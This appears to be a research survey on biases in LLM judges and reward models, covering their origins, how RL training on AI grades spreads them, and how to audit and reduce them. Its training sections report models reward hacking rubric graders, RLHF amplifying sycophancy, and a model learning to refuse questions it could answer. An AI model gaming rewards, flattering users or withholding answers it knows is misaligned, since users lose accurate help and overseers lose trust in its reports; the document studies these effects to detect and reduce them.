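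A third approach is to ask readers on several sides, here bus passengers and shopkeepers, whether the text is fair. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers. The study surveyed more than 10,000 Americans about 24 models, according to Khetan and Khetan. Because people made the judgments, the result doesn't depend on where a model places the centre, and because both parties agreed, it is harder to dismiss as partisanship. But readers can object to a true statement, and a text that seems moderate in one country may not seem so in another. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate views are political positions too.

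Fidelity to the facts should come first when they are reasonably clear, since a false claim is unacceptable even if it treats both sides equally or readers approve of it. Equal treatment is more useful when the disagreement is about values. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its guidelines for Claude, which call for accuracy on every topic and multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone still has to decide where consensus exists, and a language model's judgment on that is part of what an audit is supposed to test. Readers from several sides could check the grader by judging the same responses, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such a comparison when it published its test.

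## Where do the biases come from, and does training on AI grades pass them on?

An AI evaluator's bias toward confident or polished text could come from any stage of its training. Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, then train it on examples of good answers. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best evidence of which stage causes a bias comes from experiments in which researchers change one stage and retrain the model. Other studies show only that a bias matches a pattern in the training data, which doesn't prove that the pattern caused it.

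### Pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built from either Llama or Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave higher scores than the Gemma-based ones to words about achievement, such as "success", and lower scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

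To find out why, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families, using the same preference data and settings. The difference persisted, and it also appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. This is experimental evidence that the starting model matters. The experiment doesn't identify which texts caused the difference, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is very different from a preference for confident essays. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, after separating the effects of pretraining, instruction data and random variation between training runs.

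### Human raters

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down hedges but didn't favour certainty. Emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the answers they had rejected. A reward model behaved similarly, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. EMBER's judges had much the same pattern. These findings support a narrower claim than the common explanation that raters like confident answers and reward models copy them. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody retrained the reward model on ratings from people who tolerate hedging.

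Reward models may react differently when confidence is stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models favoured the higher score whether or not the answer had originally won its comparison.

### Do reward models share people's tastes?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had gone through a rewrite. For each trait, people compared 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then evaluated the same pairs.

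The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. They favored lists about as much as people did. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less than that for the reward models.

The biases may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had any. The reward models may have developed stronger preferences from these modest imbalances. On the rewritten pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

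Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated trait lost. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. The result shows that preference data can change these biases, but not that imbalances in the original data caused them.

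More recent reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the then leader of a major benchmark. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Length had a less consistent effect. An old model scored long answers higher. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove that bias, and those models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

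### How a small preference becomes a habit

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters choose either one is 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 57% of the time, the reward model has to score the confident answer about 0.3 higher to match them.

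Now suppose the reward model also values accuracy, so that

score = 2 × (chance that the answer is right) + 0.3 if it sounds confident.

A hedged answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 1.6. A confident answer with a 70% chance scores 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, so the reward model ranks it higher, though with a probability of only 52.5%.

The next step is to train a chatbot to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which

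new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr).

Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. The results below assume that the chatbot initially writes each of the two answers half the time.

| β | Confident answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 70.5% |

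A score difference of 0.1 is enough to make the chatbot almost always confident and less accurate. If the hedged answer were more than 15 percentage points more likely to be right than the confident one, it would score higher and training would favour it.

The effect of training also depends on how often the chatbot already shows a trait, and a very rare trait can stay rare even when the scores favour it. If the chatbot wrote the confident answer only 0.01% of the time, training with β = 30 would raise that to just 0.2%.

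### Training that rewards agreement

Shapira and colleagues use this analysis to explain sycophancy. Under weak training, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections do. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect even if the average favours corrections. In their experiments with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias, the gap in scores predicted whether the behaviour increased or decreased. These results give the mechanism some support but don't establish how much of the sycophancy in commercial models it explains.

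In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes made at the same time weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, though it described this explanation as an early assessment. Similar training may be why evaluators give kinder feedback on work the user likes.

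### Following a trait into the trained model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a single reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

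The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers become training examples, and training on them makes the habit more common still. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

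Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias to test whether training would pass it on. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen trait. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score. The table shows the training step at which the model had clearly begun to exploit each bonus.

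| Rewarded trait | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Did not spread | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | Did not spread |

The trait spread in six of the eight cases. Self-praise did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before any training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two traits didn't spread because the model rarely produced them on those tasks, which fits the formula above. Longer training might still have spread them.

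On each set of tasks, traits spread sooner when they had tended to appear in good answers early in training. This is only a correlation across six runs, but it suggests a bias towards confidence could spread quickly if confident answers also tend to be better. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a judge's natural biases would spread.

### Training on rubric grades

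When developers use rubric verdicts as training rewards, they usually give each criterion a weight, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A model can learn to raise this score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. Typical errors were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, or one that covered the right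 topic without making the required claim.

The stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three checking models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used a rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers can meet more of them. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content made up 8.6%. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric, so the link is correlational. The checking models may also have penalised length itself, though incorrect claims also increased in a separate count.

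This is also the closest evidence for the idea that vague criteria make evaluators rely on surface cues. It shows what can happen when a rubric leaves things out, which isn't quite the same as being vague. A direct test would use rubrics that differ only in how precisely they define each criterion.

Changing the rubric during training can make the reward harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this by randomly removing some criteria from the reward at each step. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

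### What spreads and what doesn't

A model trained on an AI judge's grades does not pick up all of the judge's errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Across 814 runs, they varied the grader and sometimes set its verdicts by hand.

A grader's errors barely spread to new questions when they are isolated, with no pattern that a model could learn. One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model trained on its grades, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

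Patterns did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A bias against hedging also concerns the form of an answer, so it would probably spread too, although Yue and Vance didn't test this.

Training on a judge's grades can also make a model withhold correct answers to a whole type of question. In a set of 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of those questions right, so it had learned to withhold the answers without forgetting them.

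To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a less strict judge's verdicts and changed only those on the same 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the problem.

Using several judges didn't prevent it either. When five strict judges graded by majority vote, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise warns that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share.

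In training, a bad judge's doubts spread to new questions much more than a good judge's knowledge did. Training with the answer key, or with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, corrected only about one extra answer in 100 on new questions. These results come from small models and short answers, and an attempt to repeat the test on a different kind of refusal task was inconclusive.

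## How can developers and users detect a hidden bias?

Overall accuracy and agreement figures can both fail to show a hidden bias, so detecting one requires a test designed for it. A developer can run hundreds of controlled comparisons, while a user with only a chat window can run just a few, which reveal much less.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to compare the replies that chatbots give customers. The rubric covers only accuracy and completeness, but the company wants to know whether warmth affects the verdicts.

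1. Name the feature and check that the rubric doesn't reward it. Decide in advance how large an effect would matter.
2. Write minimal pairs. "Your refund will arrive within five days" becomes "Thanks so much for your patience! Your refund will arrive within five days."
3. Have people confirm that both versions make the same claims and that one is warmer.
4. Put the warm version first in a random half of the pairs, or run every pair in both orders.
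5. Run the judge with the prompt and settings it has in real use, and rerun some pairs to measure noise.
6. Compute the signed bias score and its uncertainty.
7. Have people judge the same pairs under the same instructions, and compare.

The company should also include some pairs in which one reply really is better, because a judge that always declared a tie would otherwise look unbiased. *Judging the Judges* used 25 such pairs, each with a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges tested chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

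### Building and checking the pairs

Developers who test for bias by comparing two versions of a text often have a language model write the second version, and it may change more than they asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting a text for some other purpose. A developer who compared an original reply with a warmer rewrite could therefore mistake the effect of fewer typos for an effect of warmth.

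Their solution, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also used, is to have the model make the warm version plain again and then compare the two rewrites:

effect of warmth = average of score(warm rewrite) − score(plain rewrite of the warm rewrite).

Both versions now have their typos corrected, so typos no longer affect the comparison. The method relies on the model making the same accidental changes whether it adds or removes warmth. If it lengthens replies when adding warmth and shortens them when removing it, the comparison still mixes warmth with length.

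People then need to check the pairs without knowing which version is which. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a checker saw two texts labelled only A and B, judged which tone each had, and separately recorded whether each kept the original event and sentiment. A change in style alone didn't count as a failure.

Some faulty pairs will probably remain. In *UNMASK* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 small edits that a language model had already approved and found that six changed the correct label. At that rate, 12 of 200 pairs would be faulty, which could move the signed score by at most 0.12. A faulty template is worse because it repeats one mistake in many pairs, as may have happened in Datta and Baitalik's Hindi pilot.

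Replacing human checkers with a language model is risky. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more grammatical. Three language models chose the better sentence in 348 English pairs and agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer most people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so these percentages are rough.

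The models' false alarms were also systematic. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Those models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the good pairs that the main checking model had rejected than on those it had accepted. Removing every pair it rejected raised their scores by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number at random had no effect. These were grammar tests, but a language model checking pairs for an audit of tone could likewise discard those that would have revealed the judge's bias.

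### Order and noise

If the warm version usually comes first, a judge that favours the first answer will seem to favour warmth. *Judging the Judges* had this problem when it measured preferences for longer answers. The longer answer came first in 34 of its 50 pairs, and the original analysis did not separate the effect of length from that of position. In the corrected analysis, three of the five judges favoured longer answers, with signed scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12).

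A model's verdicts can change between runs even when its temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, as developers often do to get identical verdicts every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the same comparisons ten times at this setting on Google's cloud platform. On a benchmark called Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed 4.9% of the time, and about 40% of the time on the items where they varied at all. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Noise also depends on how close the answers are. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models, an identical rerun changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts.

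The company therefore has to measure its own judge's noise, and Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Measuring the noise matters more for a robustness rate than for a signed score, where random changes tend to cancel out.

When the number of queries is limited, new pairs usually help more than repeats. With n pairs run r times each,

variance of the average = (variation between pairs) / n + (noise between runs) / (n × r).

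Doubling the number of pairs halves both terms, but doubling the number of runs halves only the second.

### A worked example

Suppose the company tests 200 pairs of equal quality, each once and in random order. The warm version wins 130, the plain version wins 50, and 20 are ties. The signed bias score is

130/200 − 50/200 = 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40.

This is also the average if each pair counts as +1 when the warm version wins, −1 when the plain one wins and 0 for a tie. The standard error shows how much that average would typically vary if the company drew another 200 pairs of the same kind. It depends on the variance, which is the average of the squared values minus the square of the average. Wins for either version have a squared value of 1 and ties have 0, so

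variance = (130 + 50)/200 − 0.40² = 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74

standard error = √(0.74/200) ≈ 0.061

95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.061 ≈ 0.28 to 0.52.

The interval is well above zero, so the choice of pairs is very unlikely to explain the result. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

This formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For example, if the warm version won all 20 pairs, the variance would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the formula would imply no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

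The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the company made ten pairs from each of 20 original replies, pairs from the same reply would tend to give similar results. For m pairs per source with a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.92, and the interval widens to about 0.17 to 0.63. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths tests of 100 problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

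### Comparing the judge with people

People applying the same rubric might also find the warm replies slightly better. If they choose the warm version in 90 of the 200 pairs and the plain one in 70, with 40 ties, their score is +0.10, so the judge's preference is stronger by 0.30. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the interval for that difference would be about 0.13 to 0.47. Subtracting the human result from the judge's on each pair before averaging usually gives a narrower interval, because people and judges often react to the same wording.

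*Judging the Judges* made this comparison for formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content, two people chose the version with headings, lists and similar formatting 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, 53% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 18 points, so the smallest of the four gaps (16 points) may be chance, but the largest (40 points) is hard to explain that way.

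When the evaluator gives marks instead of choosing between texts, a statistical model can make the same comparison. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a family of such models and demonstrate them on simulated data. For the warmth audit, one could be

underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × warm + β₃ × (AI × warm),

where AI is 1 for the AI evaluator and 0 for a person, and warm is 1 for a warm text and 0 for a plain one. Here β₁ is how much more generous the AI is with plain texts, β₂ is the effect of warmth on people, and β₃ is its additional effect on the AI. Extra terms for individual texts and graders help to separate consistent disagreements from noise. Without β₃, a judge that was harsh on everything could be hard to distinguish from one that was harsh only on plain texts.

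### What the audit can miss

A judge's biases on different kinds of prompt can cancel out in an average. If a judge favours warmth by 0.40 in replies to complaints and disfavours it by the same amount in technical answers, its average bias over an equal mixture of the two is 0. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found a less extreme case in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model. Of seven formatting features, it favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides.

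Reporting the result for each type of text would reveal such a pattern, but each result would be less precise. If the company splits its 200 pairs evenly into four types, each confidence interval is about twice as wide. If it tests 20 types at the 95% level, it should expect about one false alarm even when there is no bias.

The test pairs may also differ from the texts the judge compares in real use. Equal pairs show a bias at its strongest. If only a fifth of real comparisons between a warm chatbot and a plain one were that close, and warmth had no effect on the rest, the overall lean would be 0.08 instead of 0.40. But warm replies may be longer and better formatted, and a judge that favours all three features could have a larger overall lean than an audit of warmth alone would measure. Drawing the original replies from real conversations makes the test more realistic. The company should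 also repeat the audit when the provider updates the model, because a new version may have different biases.

The audit's most serious limitation is that it tests only the feature someone thought to check. Word comparisons like the one Tan and colleagues applied to essay feedback can reveal unexpected differences in what an evaluator writes. Researchers have begun to automate the search for unexpected influences on its verdicts.

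### How BiasScope searches for unlisted biases

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, the teacher, to look for biases in another, the target. The search starts with a list of seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

1. The teacher picks a known bias at random for each pair and rewrites the worse answer to appeal to it, keeping the answer's conclusion as far as possible.
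2. The target judges each pair and explains its verdict. The researchers keep the pairs it gets wrong.
3. The target explains its mistaken reasoning in more depth, which tends to expose further errors.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, merges similar ones and removes any already on the list.
5. To test each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench, to appeal to that bias. If the target makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the candidate joins the list.
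6. The process repeats with the longer list, for up to four rounds.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and seven small open models as targets. The last column of the table is the average error rate on answers rewritten to appeal to the accepted biases.

| Target model | Biases accepted | Error rate, original answers | Error rate, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
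| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The accepted biases include "novelty bias", a preference for new or unusual information, and "exact match bias", a preference for answers that repeat the wording of a source. Few people would have thought to test for these.

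The counts are probably too high. A candidate passes if the error rate rises by any amount, and a rewrite with no real effect would raise it about half the time by chance. The method also compares a rewritten answer with an original one, so it has the problem that Reber and colleagues identified. The teacher is much larger than the targets, and its rewrites may simply be more polished.

Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that the rewriting had turned wrong answers into right ones. They used a separate model to check whether the two answers in each pair agreed. The answers agreed in 8.5% of rewritten pairs and 6.6% of original pairs, a difference too small to explain most of the effect.

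The second was length. On another benchmark, rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. Mistral's rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after the cuts. Most of the increase disappeared, though Lai and colleagues emphasise that some remained. Cutting the answers may have removed the biased passages as well as the extra length, so we can't tell from this check how much of the effect came from length.

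The researchers also used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They made 6,200 altered pairs, kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders, and had people remove 163 in which both answers reached the same result. On the remaining 1,178, four of five strong models did no better than guessing. GPT-4o had an error rate of 74.7%, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of the five, had one of 20.4%. Because the biases came from a very small model, these results suggest that searches that need little compute can expose weaknesses in larger models. But the test contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B had already got wrong, so these aren't the error rates to expect in ordinary use.

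### A stricter search

Wang and colleagues use a language model to search for biases in reward models. It looks at answers and their scores, proposes features that might explain the high scores, and then proposes variations on the most promising features. To count as a bias, a feature must raise the reward model's score but make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to prefer the answer. Three models write the test pairs, which makes it less likely that one model's rewriting habits explain the result. Of 17 candidate biases for Skywork-V2-8B, ten were statistically significant on new prompts.

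The strangest bias was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led it to test spelling mistakes first. Those lowered the score, but a later variation, extra spacing, raised it.

Because Claude is the standard for what is undesirable, the search can't find a bias that Claude shares. Both methods are also better at suggesting possible biases than at proving them. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, identified six suspected biases from just 50 answer pairs, including preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty stated in numbers. A developer can run the full audit on each suspected bias, with human checks.

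### Evaluators that look at images

Some evaluators judge answers about pictures, such as a student's description of a graph. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests whether these evaluators use all the input they receive. In the test, 26 models score answers from 1 to 10 before and after a controlled change to the question or image, using 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks.

Five of the changes remove or replace something essential, so the score ought to fall. If y is the score before the change and z the score after it, the sensitivity to that change is the average of

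(y − z) / (y − 1),

with any rise in the score counting as zero. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8 = 0.5. The other four changes are irrelevant to the answer's quality, so the score ought to stay the same. The stability is the average of

1 − |y − z| / (the largest possible change from y).

A change from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. For both measures, 1 is ideal.

| Change | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
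|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | Sensitivity | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Blank question | Sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Black image and blank question | Sensitivity | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | Sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Image description added to the question | Stability | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
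| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Stability | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Visual changes that keep the meaning | Stability | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Related words printed on the image | Stability | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Most models gave lower scores when the question was unrelated, but often did not when the image was missing. GPT-5.1's sensitivity of 0.20 means that an answer it scored 9 with the image and question would typically still get about 7.4 without either. Such an evaluator probably rewards how plausible the answer sounds, which a text-only test would not reveal.

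Lee and colleagues let three of the models decline to score, to address the objection that an evaluator can't score sensibly without the image and shouldn't have to. GPT-5 mini declined on 17.2% of samples, and its overall result barely changed, from 0.612 to 0.595. The stability figures are harder to interpret because they include ordinary noise and don't show whether an irrelevant change raised or lowered the score.

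### A check for someone with only a chat window

Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot whether a cover letter meets the requirements in an advert. The applicant can adapt the audit by asking for a yes or no and changing one thing at a time:

- Ask the original question several times.
- Reverse the question by asking whether the letter falls short of the requirements. The answer should reverse too.
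- Remove names and anything else that identifies the writer, then ask the original question.
- Flatten the tone by hand, cutting phrases such as "I'm thrilled" and "I think" but keeping every fact, then ask the original question.

Each query needs a new chat with memory turned off, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The applicant should repeat each version the same number of times, and can also swap "yes or no" for "no or yes", as in Huang's crossed design.

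Repeating each test matters because a judge's verdict can change even when the question doesn't. *Jagged Judges* (2026), whose protocol runs each item ten times, reports that 2% to 9% of leading models' verdicts changed when questions were repeated. In a spot check, Rao and Callison-Burch had a current judge called Luna repeat 82 judgments, and it changed 11. If a verdict changes once from yes to no after the applicant removes a name, that is therefore weak evidence of bias.

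A few repeats can establish only a very large effect. Suppose the applicant asks about each of two versions five times and gets five yeses and five noes in total. If the change made no difference, all the yeses would go to one version only 0.8% of the time, so a complete reversal is fairly strong evidence that it did. But a split of four yeses to one, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance 21% of the time. With three queries per version, even a complete reversal would happen by chance 10% of the time. A verdict may also be unstable after five yeses in a row, because the chatbot could still answer no in up to 45% of further runs.

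Even a convincing reversal applies only to that letter. It shows that the verdict depends on something that may be irrelevant, which is a good reason to ask a person for a second opinion. It does not show that the chatbot treats names or enthusiasm the same way in other letters. A stable verdict does not rule out bias either, since a bias that changes one verdict in ten would leave most letters unaffected. Ten applicants who each tested their own letter would learn more about the chatbot than one applicant who ran the same total number of tests on a single letter.

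## What reduces the bias, and what does it cost?

A developer who finds a bias can change the evaluator's input, the instructions for giving a verdict, the choice of judge models, or the way verdicts are counted. Most of these remedies require extra model calls or human time, and some improve agreement with people without reducing the bias.

### Longer prompts and swapped answers

*Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026 by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, compares nine ways of running a judge, one of which is a plain prompt. Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025 on 400 MT-Bench comparisons that people had already voted on. The main strategies were:

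- both orders: the judge sees each pair twice with the answers swapped, and a changed verdict counts as a tie
- rubric: the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning
- reasoning: the judge analyses the answers step by step before its verdict
- combined: one prompt asks for the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge runs it in both orders.

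The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

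The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5, and both gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro barely changed. Gemini Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement, though only 71%, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude cost 1.5 cents. The 71% includes ties, so it should be compared with GPT-4's 66% in 2023, not its 85%.

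Soumik also measured the judges' biases on pairs of answers with the same content. The table shows signed bias scores. A positive score means the judge favoured formatted answers (with headings, lists and bold text) or longer ones.

| Judge | Formatting, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
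| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Order effects were at most 0.04, so swapping the answers could remove very little net position bias. The combined strategy moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. It also left the preference for formatting almost unchanged. Claude's rose from +0.68 to +0.73, and Gemini Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.74. Reasoning alone reduced these scores to +0.49 and +0.60.

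The paper is inconsistent about length. One of its four main claims is that every judge prefers shorter answers, but this claim is apparently left over from the uncorrected analysis. The table uses the corrected figures.

If the combined strategy didn't reduce the bias, something else must have improved agreement. Gemini Flash probably agreed with people more often partly because it called more ties. People called 24% of the comparisons ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Claude's ties fell from 24% to 12%, so it probably became better at picking the winner.

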